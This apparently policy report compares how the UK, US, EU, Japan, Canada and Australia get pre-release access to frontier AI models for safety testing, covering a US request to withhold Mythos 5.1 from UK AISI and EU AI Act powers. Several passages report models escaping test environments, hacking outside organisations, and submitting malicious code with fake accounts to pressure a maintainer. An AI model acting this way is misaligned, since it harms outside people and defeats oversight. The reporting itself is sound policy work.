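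That last claim is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the month. If the policy covered every frontier model, UK AISI could have tested Astra only after an American review, and nobody has said that this happened. The timing of the White House's request is also unclear. Butcher placed it in September and wrote that it had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but a test before a launch on 1 September would have taken place in August or earlier. Either the White House approached Anthropic before September, or Anthropic was already following some other American instruction. The wording of Anthropic's announcement suggests that the US government was involved by the day of the launch.

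Butcher also described the request as an order and its reversal as the end of a ban. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and Stan both used the word "asked". No public account mentions a letter, a licence requirement or a penalty, so "request" is the better description. Anthropic could have shown Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI without breaking any known rule.

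Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. It has not given its reasons, but they probably include Commerce's shutdown of its two best models in June, its court fight with the Pentagon, and its preparations to go public. Anthropic had also written in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The September request did not go through such a process, and Anthropic is not known to have objected. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so its conduct after the Astra test is uncertain.

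Britain's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not mention the missing model. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it. The prime minister met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, but there is no public record of whether they discussed testing. The lobbying that followed was private.

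### The American reason

The White House gave the same reason as in June, that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that has it increases the risk that a spy or a careless employee could cause harm. A government might therefore reasonably want to repair its own networks first.

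An incident in Britain shows that the danger is real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes how models acted against real people outside the test during the institute's hacking evaluations in July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and the institute has since worked on the security of its test environment. No report connects the incident with the September request, but an American official could have cited it to argue for caution.

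Still, the reason applies better to a general release than to a test. UK AISI is a single government body whose job is to study dangerous models, and its findings help developers repair them. British and American agencies also run much of the same software, so a flaw that testers find in London may need fixing in Washington too. Chatham House warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence that governments need in a shared crisis. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter in June, calling it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without good reason.

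The American explanation also combined two conditions that would take different amounts of time to meet. Testing a model before UK AISI does might take a month, the maximum in the executive order. Securing American systems has no obvious end, because agencies keep finding flaws and each new model may find more. The delay over Mythos 5.1 suggests that the second condition mattered. American organisations already had the model on 1 September, so the government had presumably finished any pre-release review by then, but UK AISI was still waiting more than three weeks later.

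### How long the access was missing

The 17 days given for the interruption is the time between two newspaper stories, Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report on 11 October that the request had been reversed. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) gives the launch date as 1 September, 23 days before the first story and 40 days before the second.

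UK AISI went without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 23 days after its launch, and for about 40 days if access returned when the Telegraph reported it. The true delay is probably longer, since the institute would normally have received the model before its release. No public source says when UK AISI received Mythos 5.1, or confirms that it ever did.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI is known to have missed before release. It may also have missed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated all three as covered by the request, but neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article appeared. The request makes it plausible that the three models went untested in Britain but doesn't prove it, particularly for OpenAI, which had let the institute test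 Astra less than three weeks earlier.

Access had resumed by December, when UK AISI published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. These results are stronger evidence of renewed access than the October newspaper reports, because they show that Anthropic again gave the institute a model from the family it had withheld. They do not show whether UK AISI had as much time as before, or whether it had to wait for an American test to finish.

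### Why the White House reversed itself

No American official has publicly explained the reversal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, gives no reason for it, and the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The only published explanation, from the Telegraph as relayed by Butcher, credits private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. He may well deserve the credit, but the account suits the British government and leaves out what he said and whether he offered anything in return.

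American agencies may simply have finished their work on Mythos 5.1. In that case the White House conceded little, and it could ask for the same delay with the next powerful model. But the Telegraph's report suggests a change that extends beyond Mythos 5.1. According to Reuters, developers could now give Britain early access to models without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher's version also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models UK AISI could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

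Reuters connected the reversal with a softer American attitude to AI safety. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. The timing fits that explanation, but a government can want incident reports from its own companies and still delay testing by foreign testers.

The White House restored Britain's access without making it give up its public position on regulation. Narayan was due to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump thought they should largely do so. This is modest evidence that British testers can keep their access while ministers disagree with Washington about policy. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if UK AISI itself published a finding that embarrassed the White House.

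The end of the June ban is better documented: Lutnick explained in a letter, since made public, why he was relaxing it for American partners. Anthropic had negotiated with the government for about two and a half weeks, and large American companies wanted its product back. UK AISI's access had no comparable support from American customers, so the June reversal is weak evidence that Washington will always give way to an ally.

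In September UK AISI lost its early access to a major model because Anthropic complied with a request it was legally free to refuse. Critics of the British government have proposed a law requiring tests before release. Such a law would give a developer a reason to resist a similar request, but it could not remove an American export ban.

The reversal also leaves in place the executive order of 2 June, whose timetable can leave allies too little time to test even without a ban. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented American model, gives the US government 30 days to review it and plans to release it the day after the review ends. If UK AISI may start only when the Americans have finished, it has one day. To give it two weeks, the developer would have to postpone the launch by almost two weeks while its competitors kept selling. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same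 time, as they may have done with Fable 5, but no published rule requires the White House to allow it.

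## Getting access by law: the EU's powers and British proposals

The EU AI Office is the only allied institute with a legal right to demand access to a model. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". By early December the office had publicly used its new powers only to ask questions.

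### From a document request to a fine

Four articles of the Act set out what the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, can do about a model.

| Article | Power | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Must give its reasons and a deadline | Requests to more than 30 developers; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
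| 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to test it | Documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | No known use |
| 93 | Require fixes; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Must be necessary and appropriate | No known use |
| 101 | Fine the developer | Must send preliminary findings and hear the reply | No fines |

Under Article 91 the Commission can ask developers for the technical documents they must already keep and any other information it needs to check their compliance. The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, reports more than thirty recipients and describes one set of questions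 about safety and another about copyright.

Article 92 lets the office check a developer's answers against the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of 27 July, the office can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient to show whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate one to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before demanding access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

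The EU's rules allow much deeper access than anything in the British memoranda. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists remote queries, source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which matters because a developer could use logged test questions to train its next model to pass the tests. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

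A developer cannot lawfully withdraw access that the Commission has ordered, so on paper the AI Office has more infrastructure authority than any other allied institute. It also has design authority, because it chooses the tests and the testers.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

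Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents or access, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* adds that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

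The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the office's remit in July. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. This would cover ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models that run it.

### Four months of questions

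The office began enforcing the Act just after two serious incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents, after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the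 requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

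This order is roughly consistent with the Act, which makes unsatisfactory documents one of the grounds for an evaluation. But the office still learns about these incidents largely from the companies it is investigating.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

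The safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators, so it can meet this commitment without any testing by the AI Office.

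Signatories must also give the office a Model Report by the time they put the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one, so the public may be using a model before the office has read the complete results.

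The company can also redact the report where national security law requires it. If the US government classified a finding about the hacking capabilities of Heron, the hypothetical American model, the company could leave that finding out of the version it sent to the AI Office. The AI Office would then have to run its own tests to discover the same thing.

### The attempt to obtain Mythos

In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act, but it could cite the Code. Regnier said the Code required Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions, a website citing Courthouse News, reported that the Commission was seeking information about the model's systemic risks under the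 Act. Even on Regnier's reading, the Code did not require Anthropic to let the AI Office examine the model.

On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed to the European Parliament that the Commission did not have access to the model. By 11 May the two sides had held four or five meetings, and the Commission still had no access. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once the enforcement powers began in August.

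OpenAI took advantage of the impasse by offering the Commission access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for the company. OpenAI was soon sharing the model with the AI Office, businesses and governments, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. So the AI Office got a restricted American model in the spring without using any legal power, partly because a competitor saw an advantage in supplying it.

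Schaefer reported that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in the same article that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI. Both explanations are plausible. UK AISI also benefited from timing, because it tested Mythos before the April launch and the White House took closer control of access afterwards.

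Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May, and on 1 June the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that Anthropic had offered access. The conditions were not yet settled. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that it was undecided how much Anthropic would see of the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that the two sides also had to agree how to keep the model secure on European premises.

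This was an offer to join Project Glasswing. ENISA would have learned something about the model's abilities by using it to repair software, but it would not have measured how well the safeguards worked or how much the model could help an attacker. Those questions concern the AI Office, and no report suggests that Anthropic offered to let the AI Office test the model.

The American export ban interrupted even this arrangement on 12 June. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that an Anthropic employee told the European Parliament in July, after the ban had ended, that Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It is unclear whether ENISA was one of them.

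### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The Commission's new powers might not have given it access to Mythos in April even if they had already been in force. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. But Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the resulting duties apply only if the developer puts its model on the EU market.

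A company can put a model on the EU market without launching it publicly. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) lists the Commission's examples, which include offering a model through a software library, a programming interface or a cloud service. Supplying a model free of charge can also count. If Anthropic had given a single European bank access to Mythos through Glasswing, it would arguably have put the model on the EU market.

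The Act is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Stan wrote that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, but this definition makes that doubtful. If Heron's developer were still training it in California two months before launch, the AI Office would struggle to show that Article 92 applied.

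*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law may reach further than this. The explanatory part of the Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include the developer's own use of it in the EU. If engineers in the developer's Dublin office used Heron as a coding assistant in the weeks before its release, then on this argument Heron would already be on the EU market, and the AI Office could demand to test it.

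Two exemptions weaken the argument. The same passage exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer could rely on either exemption, or avoid the dispute by keeping Heron away from its European staff.

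The current investigations could clarify some of this. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both report doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this, because developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's life, including before release. Once a model is on sale, the AI Office could therefore examine what the company did before launch. That would help it punish carelessness, but would come too late for it to warn anyone before the launch.

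A company can also keep a model out of Europe altogether. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out in discussing Chinese open-weight models that the Act cannot guarantee that a developer will be subject to European jurisdiction. American companies are easier to reach because they sell other products in the EU, but the Commission cannot fine a company for declining to release a model there. The Commission would not say in September which versions of the models were available in Europe.

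### When American law forbids compliance

Suppose Heron is on sale in Europe and the Commission orders its developer to hand over the parameters within two weeks. The US Commerce Department then forbids the company to give them to any foreign national. Article 92 contains no exception for this situation. The developer could explain the problem and ask for more time, which the Commission may grant, but an extension would not help unless the US government lifted the ban.

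The company would almost certainly obey the US government. If its annual turnover were €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million, which would be painful but affordable. American export control law punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison, and most of the executives who would have to approve the transfer live in the United States.

After that, much would depend on how broad the American order was. If it cut off all foreign users, as the June ban did, the Commission's threat to withdraw Heron from the market would have no force, because Europeans would already have lost it. If it blocked only the transfer of parameters, the company would still have European customers to lose, and so a strong commercial reason to lobby Washington for an exemption or to offer the AI Office remote queries instead. Commerce would also find remote queries harder to prohibit, since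 it is doubtful that they count as exports.

European law should be more useful against an American request like the one that kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A developer that had received an order under Article 92 could tell the White House that refusing the order would be illegal. Nobody has tested this, and the order would have to come first. The EU may be unable to issue a valid order for a model that has not reached its market.

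### Staff, experts and computers

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to supervise a market. AI Office officials told Politico in April that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

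Outside experts could fill part of the shortage. The Commission can choose them through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any contract an expert had with a developer in the 12 months before the evaluation. This rule is sensible but will probably complicate hiring, because developers are among the main customers for this kind of work. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including evaluations of hacking, weapons-related risks and loss of control.

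The computing power the office needs depends on the access it demands. If it tests through remote queries, the developer's computers do most of the computing, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission set a minimum speed and volume for the queries so that the company can't slow the testers down. If the office takes the parameters, it needs secure machines able to run a frontier model, and even more computing power to retrain one. It would also have to protect the parameters from theft by foreign intelligence services.

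Legal access takes time as well. The AI Office would normally request documents, wait for the answers, decide that they were inadequate, consult the AI Board and issue a decision with a deadline. Even if each step took only two weeks, testing would start ten weeks after the office first became concerned. The Board met on 18 November and expected to meet again in early March, although Article 92 does not require the office to wait for a meeting.

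Three civil society groups made a related criticism in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. They noted that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including companies' own evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission would need far more than 36 people to do this for several companies at once.

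### Proposals for a British law

British ministers have been promising legislation since 2024. In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. UK AISI still has no legal power to require testing.

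The loss of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 revived interest in legal access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The following month Narayan was due to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Butcher reports would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Burnham's suggestion of placing independent experts inside AI companies came closer to addressing the problem, but as reported, neither proposal would give UK AISI a right to demand a model.

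A memorandum might require a company to give notice and written reasons when it withholds a model, and a modest law could make that requirement legally binding. A stronger law could guarantee UK AISI a fixed period of access, perhaps 20 working days. Parliament could also let the institute delay a release until the developer had fixed a serious fault, but that would make the institute a regulator, and companies would treat its questions as coming from one.

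The best argument for compulsion is that the threat of a British fine would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House's request in September. A common rule would also stop a developer from gaining an advantage over its competitors by skipping the test. UK AISI could publish an unwelcome finding with less fear of losing access to the next model.

Opponents reply that developers would become less helpful. UK AISI benefits from help that a statute could not easily require, such as an engineer's quick explanation of an odd result or a company's willingness to try a fix overnight. A company under a legal duty might send every question through its lawyers and provide only the minimum.

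The events of spring 2026 are weak evidence that legal powers drive developers away. UK AISI, which had no legal powers, tested Mythos before its launch, while the EU, whose powers had not yet taken effect, was still negotiating in June. But the two bodies also differed in reputation and timing, and OpenAI gave the AI Office its hacking model although it would soon be subject to the same law. The approaching deadline may even have encouraged Anthropic to make its offer.

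Delay is a more predictable drawback. A guaranteed 20 working days would postpone Heron's launch by about four weeks if the developer delivered only the final version, but would add little delay if the British and American tests ran at the same time. The developer could also launch everywhere else first, leaving British hospitals and banks without a tool that their attackers might already have. It could do this more easily to Britain than to the EU, which is a much larger market.

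Ministers could reduce both drawbacks by keeping the voluntary arrangement and adding a power to order access only when a company refuses. The EU's structured dialogue works on a similar principle. Such a power would leave everyday cooperation unchanged, but it would not deter refusals if companies believed that ministers would never use it against an American firm.

Britain would have more leverage if it acted with others. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) doubts that middle powers can solve an AI cyber crisis through regulation, but argues that they can bargain better as a bloc because AI companies want their trust and business. If Britain and the EU demanded the same access on the same timetable, a developer could prepare one package for both, and would have to give up both markets to avoid the test.

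## Choosing a role with little early access: Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan, Canada and Australia have neither the EU's legal right to demand access to a model nor Britain's record of testing models before release, so each has had to find other work for its institute. Japan's institute has mostly written guides and built Japanese-language tests, Canada's pays for academic research, and Australia's, which opened only in June 2026, mainly advises its own government.

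### Japan's coordinating institute

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 to bring together existing expertise from across the state. An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists twelve participating ministries and agencies and five technical bodies, including the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. A steering committee reviews the institute's projects. It sits under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

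This arrangement gives a small institute direct contact with the ministries that run hospitals, police and defence, but it also slows the institute down. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose partners follow different rules for handling information, and says that its layers of governance make a quick response difficult. The arrangement could also put off developers, because a company lending out an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could see it. UK AISI can answer that more easily because it belongs to a single ministry.

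The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. In April, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, that with so few staff it could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The National Institute of Informatics had made datasets for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and the safety institute had passed them to other countries under its own name. It had also released as its own a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers, built by the electronics company NEC and other contractors. Nobody at the safety institute was checking models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' political views.

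The Cabinet Office had a reason to make things sound bad because it was arguing for more resources, but the institute's own status report supports its account. The report lists guides to red-teaming, data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. It describes no test of a named frontier model apart from the Network's joint exercises.

By April the government had raised supplementary funding from ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 budget to ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much, although some of the new money is for research on robots that work alongside people. It plans for the institute to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had asked in December 2025 for 200, to match Britain. Ministries are to lend the institute 13 officials, including five to work on areas such as safety guidelines for health care and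 finance, three on security, and one on relations with foreign institutes.

The governing party wants developers to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before their release. The Cabinet Office's roadmap starts with building a test environment in fiscal 2026. Evaluations would follow by fiscal 2028, including tests of whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. This timetable is slow, given that a model's abilities can change noticeably within a month.

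The Cabinet Office also sorted other countries' approaches into three types. Britain and the United States build testing expertise inside government, the EU relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities. Japan hopes to combine the best of all three. These approaches could conflict, because developers share unreleased models only with people who keep secrets, while a consortium that builds shared tests needs companies and academics to exchange what they know.

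The plan also has a gap that more staff would not fill. One participant in the consultations was concerned that Japan had no forum for working out its position towards other countries on AI safety. If the institute had sound evidence of a danger that the US government had played down, it might have no settled way of deciding whether to say so.

### Testing in Japanese

A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese, because its developer did most of the safety training in English. American testers have little reason to look for this, so it is a natural speciality for a Japanese institute.

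In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released a free tool that turns its guides into test questions and datasets. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, and a separate group began designing common safety benchmarks. *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami, May 2026) presents JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The institute's research partners do much of the underlying work. Its *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists a safety dataset and a large experiment with human evaluators at the National Institute of Informatics, and another partner's software for checking models' answers against the web. Human evaluators are useful here because an automated scorer developed for English may misread an indirect refusal in Japanese.

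Suppose that Heron, the invented American model, refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests in English and 80 of the same requests in Japanese. US CAISI reports a failure rate of 3% and Japan's institute reports 20%. Both figures are correct, and American officials could hardly dismiss the Japanese one, since they would have no Japanese-language results of their own. But these tests measure Heron's safeguards rather than its capabilities. If Heron can break into a hospital network, it can do so whatever language the attacker speaks, so Japanese-language tests add little to the evidence about that ability.

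The benchmarks also have a design weakness. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan from the industry ministry that funds this work, calls for one set of questions and answers for training models and another, "very similar" set for evaluating them. A developer that trained on the first set would probably do well on the second, even if its model still failed on requests worded differently. The ministry also wants to publish the datasets, which would let developers train on the test questions. The institute could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but it would then need staff to keep writing new ones. The weakness matters more because the ministry wants to use the benchmarks in a certification scheme for AI systems.

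### Japan's agreements and its access to Mythos

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, which its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes as an agreement to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models. The agreement with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, is vaguer. The two sides will "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

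Neither summary mentions access to models. The institute may still get it, since Anthropic's memorandum with Britain doesn't mention early access either and UK AISI got it anyway. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, but the published summaries include no commitment by the companies to supply them.

On the day of the Anthropic signing, Prime Minister Takaichi met the company's leadership, thanked it for working with the institute and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. The institute's stated purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Trustworthy testing could help with that, because businesses are more likely to adopt products that a competent tester has checked. It would still be awkward for the institute to publish a damaging finding about a company whose investment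 the prime minister was seeking.

Japan received Claude Mythos in June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced it. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access on 2 June to organisations including the government and several banks. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies on repairing software. There is no public record of Japan's safety institute receiving or testing the model. Anthropic offered the model to Japan and to the EU's cybersecurity agency for repairing software rather than for evaluation.

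The American export ban followed ten days later. On 19 June the Japanese government released a draft revision of its basic plan for AI. The draft proposes closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) says it was written with models like Mythos in mind. In its status report, the institute says Japan should explore joint assessments with companies while "closely monitoring the cooperation between the U.S. government and private companies". For now, Japan is trying to get better access through closer ties with the countries and companies it already depends on.

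### Canada's research money and the Tumbler Ridge case

Canada's institute splits its work between two bodies. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out government-directed projects, while CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that academics propose. The institute also spends money abroad. In July 2025 it joined UK AISI in announcing the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human values. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion (roughly £15 million).

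Academics can publish findings that a ministry would rather keep quiet, and the government can direct its own researchers to urgent problems. Neither group has UK AISI's early access. If Granados Hernández was right that UK AISI was the only non-American body able to judge Mythos's safety, then Canada's institute did not test Mythos before its limited release in April 2026.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, took the unusual step that year of calling OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa after a mass shooting in February in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI had earlier banned the alleged attacker from ChatGPT over troubling conversations. Osman (2026) reports in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that employees had considered alerting the police months before the shooting but decided that the messages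 did not point to an imminent danger. Solomon wanted the team to explain how the company made such decisions.

OpenAI quickly made concessions. In a letter to Solomon on 26 February, it promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly broke its rules on violence (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, 2026). It also said that it would have reported the messages under its new guidelines (Osman, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, 2026). In a video call with Solomon the following week, Sam Altman agreed that ChatGPT would direct people in distress to local services (BetaKit, *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Bélisle-Pipon (2026) lists two further commitments, a review of accounts the company had already flagged and access to its safety office for Canadian experts, but argues that the government's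 response falls short of durable governance.

On 10 April Solomon said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he said, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

OpenAI's written protocols let the institute judge whether the threshold for calling the police is sensible, but it needs case records to find out whether employees follow them. Suppose OpenAI flagged 1,000 Canadian accounts for violent content and reported 20 of them. Reviewers would learn most from a sample of the other 980, where they could find threats the company had missed. They would also need to read the conversations, which raises privacy questions that testing a model usually avoids.

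Canada got this far without a new law, and its institute had no reputation for finding flaws that OpenAI wanted fixed. The company was under pressure because people had died and it had known something about the alleged attacker. Such pressure fades, and it probably wouldn't help Canada get an unreleased hacking model, particularly if Washington objected. But it gave the institute a question on which it didn't need to defer to the United States. Canada decides when a company should report a Canadian user to Canadian police, and the institute can interpret the evidence, publish its view and advise on new rules without contradicting any American finding.

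### Australia's new institute

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. An internal plan that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describes the institute's objective as "a trusted, technically rigorous capability" for monitoring and testing AI and sharing information about its risks. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the institute would also help ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law and advise where the law needed updating.

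Australia's AI Safety Institute began work on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the institute has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Failure First, an independent blog, puts the institute's launch budget at A$29.9 million, a figure best treated as tentative.

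Anthropic made an agreement with the Australian government two months before the institute opened. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), published on 1 April, records the two sides' "shared understanding and intent". GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it will share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and take part in joint evaluations.

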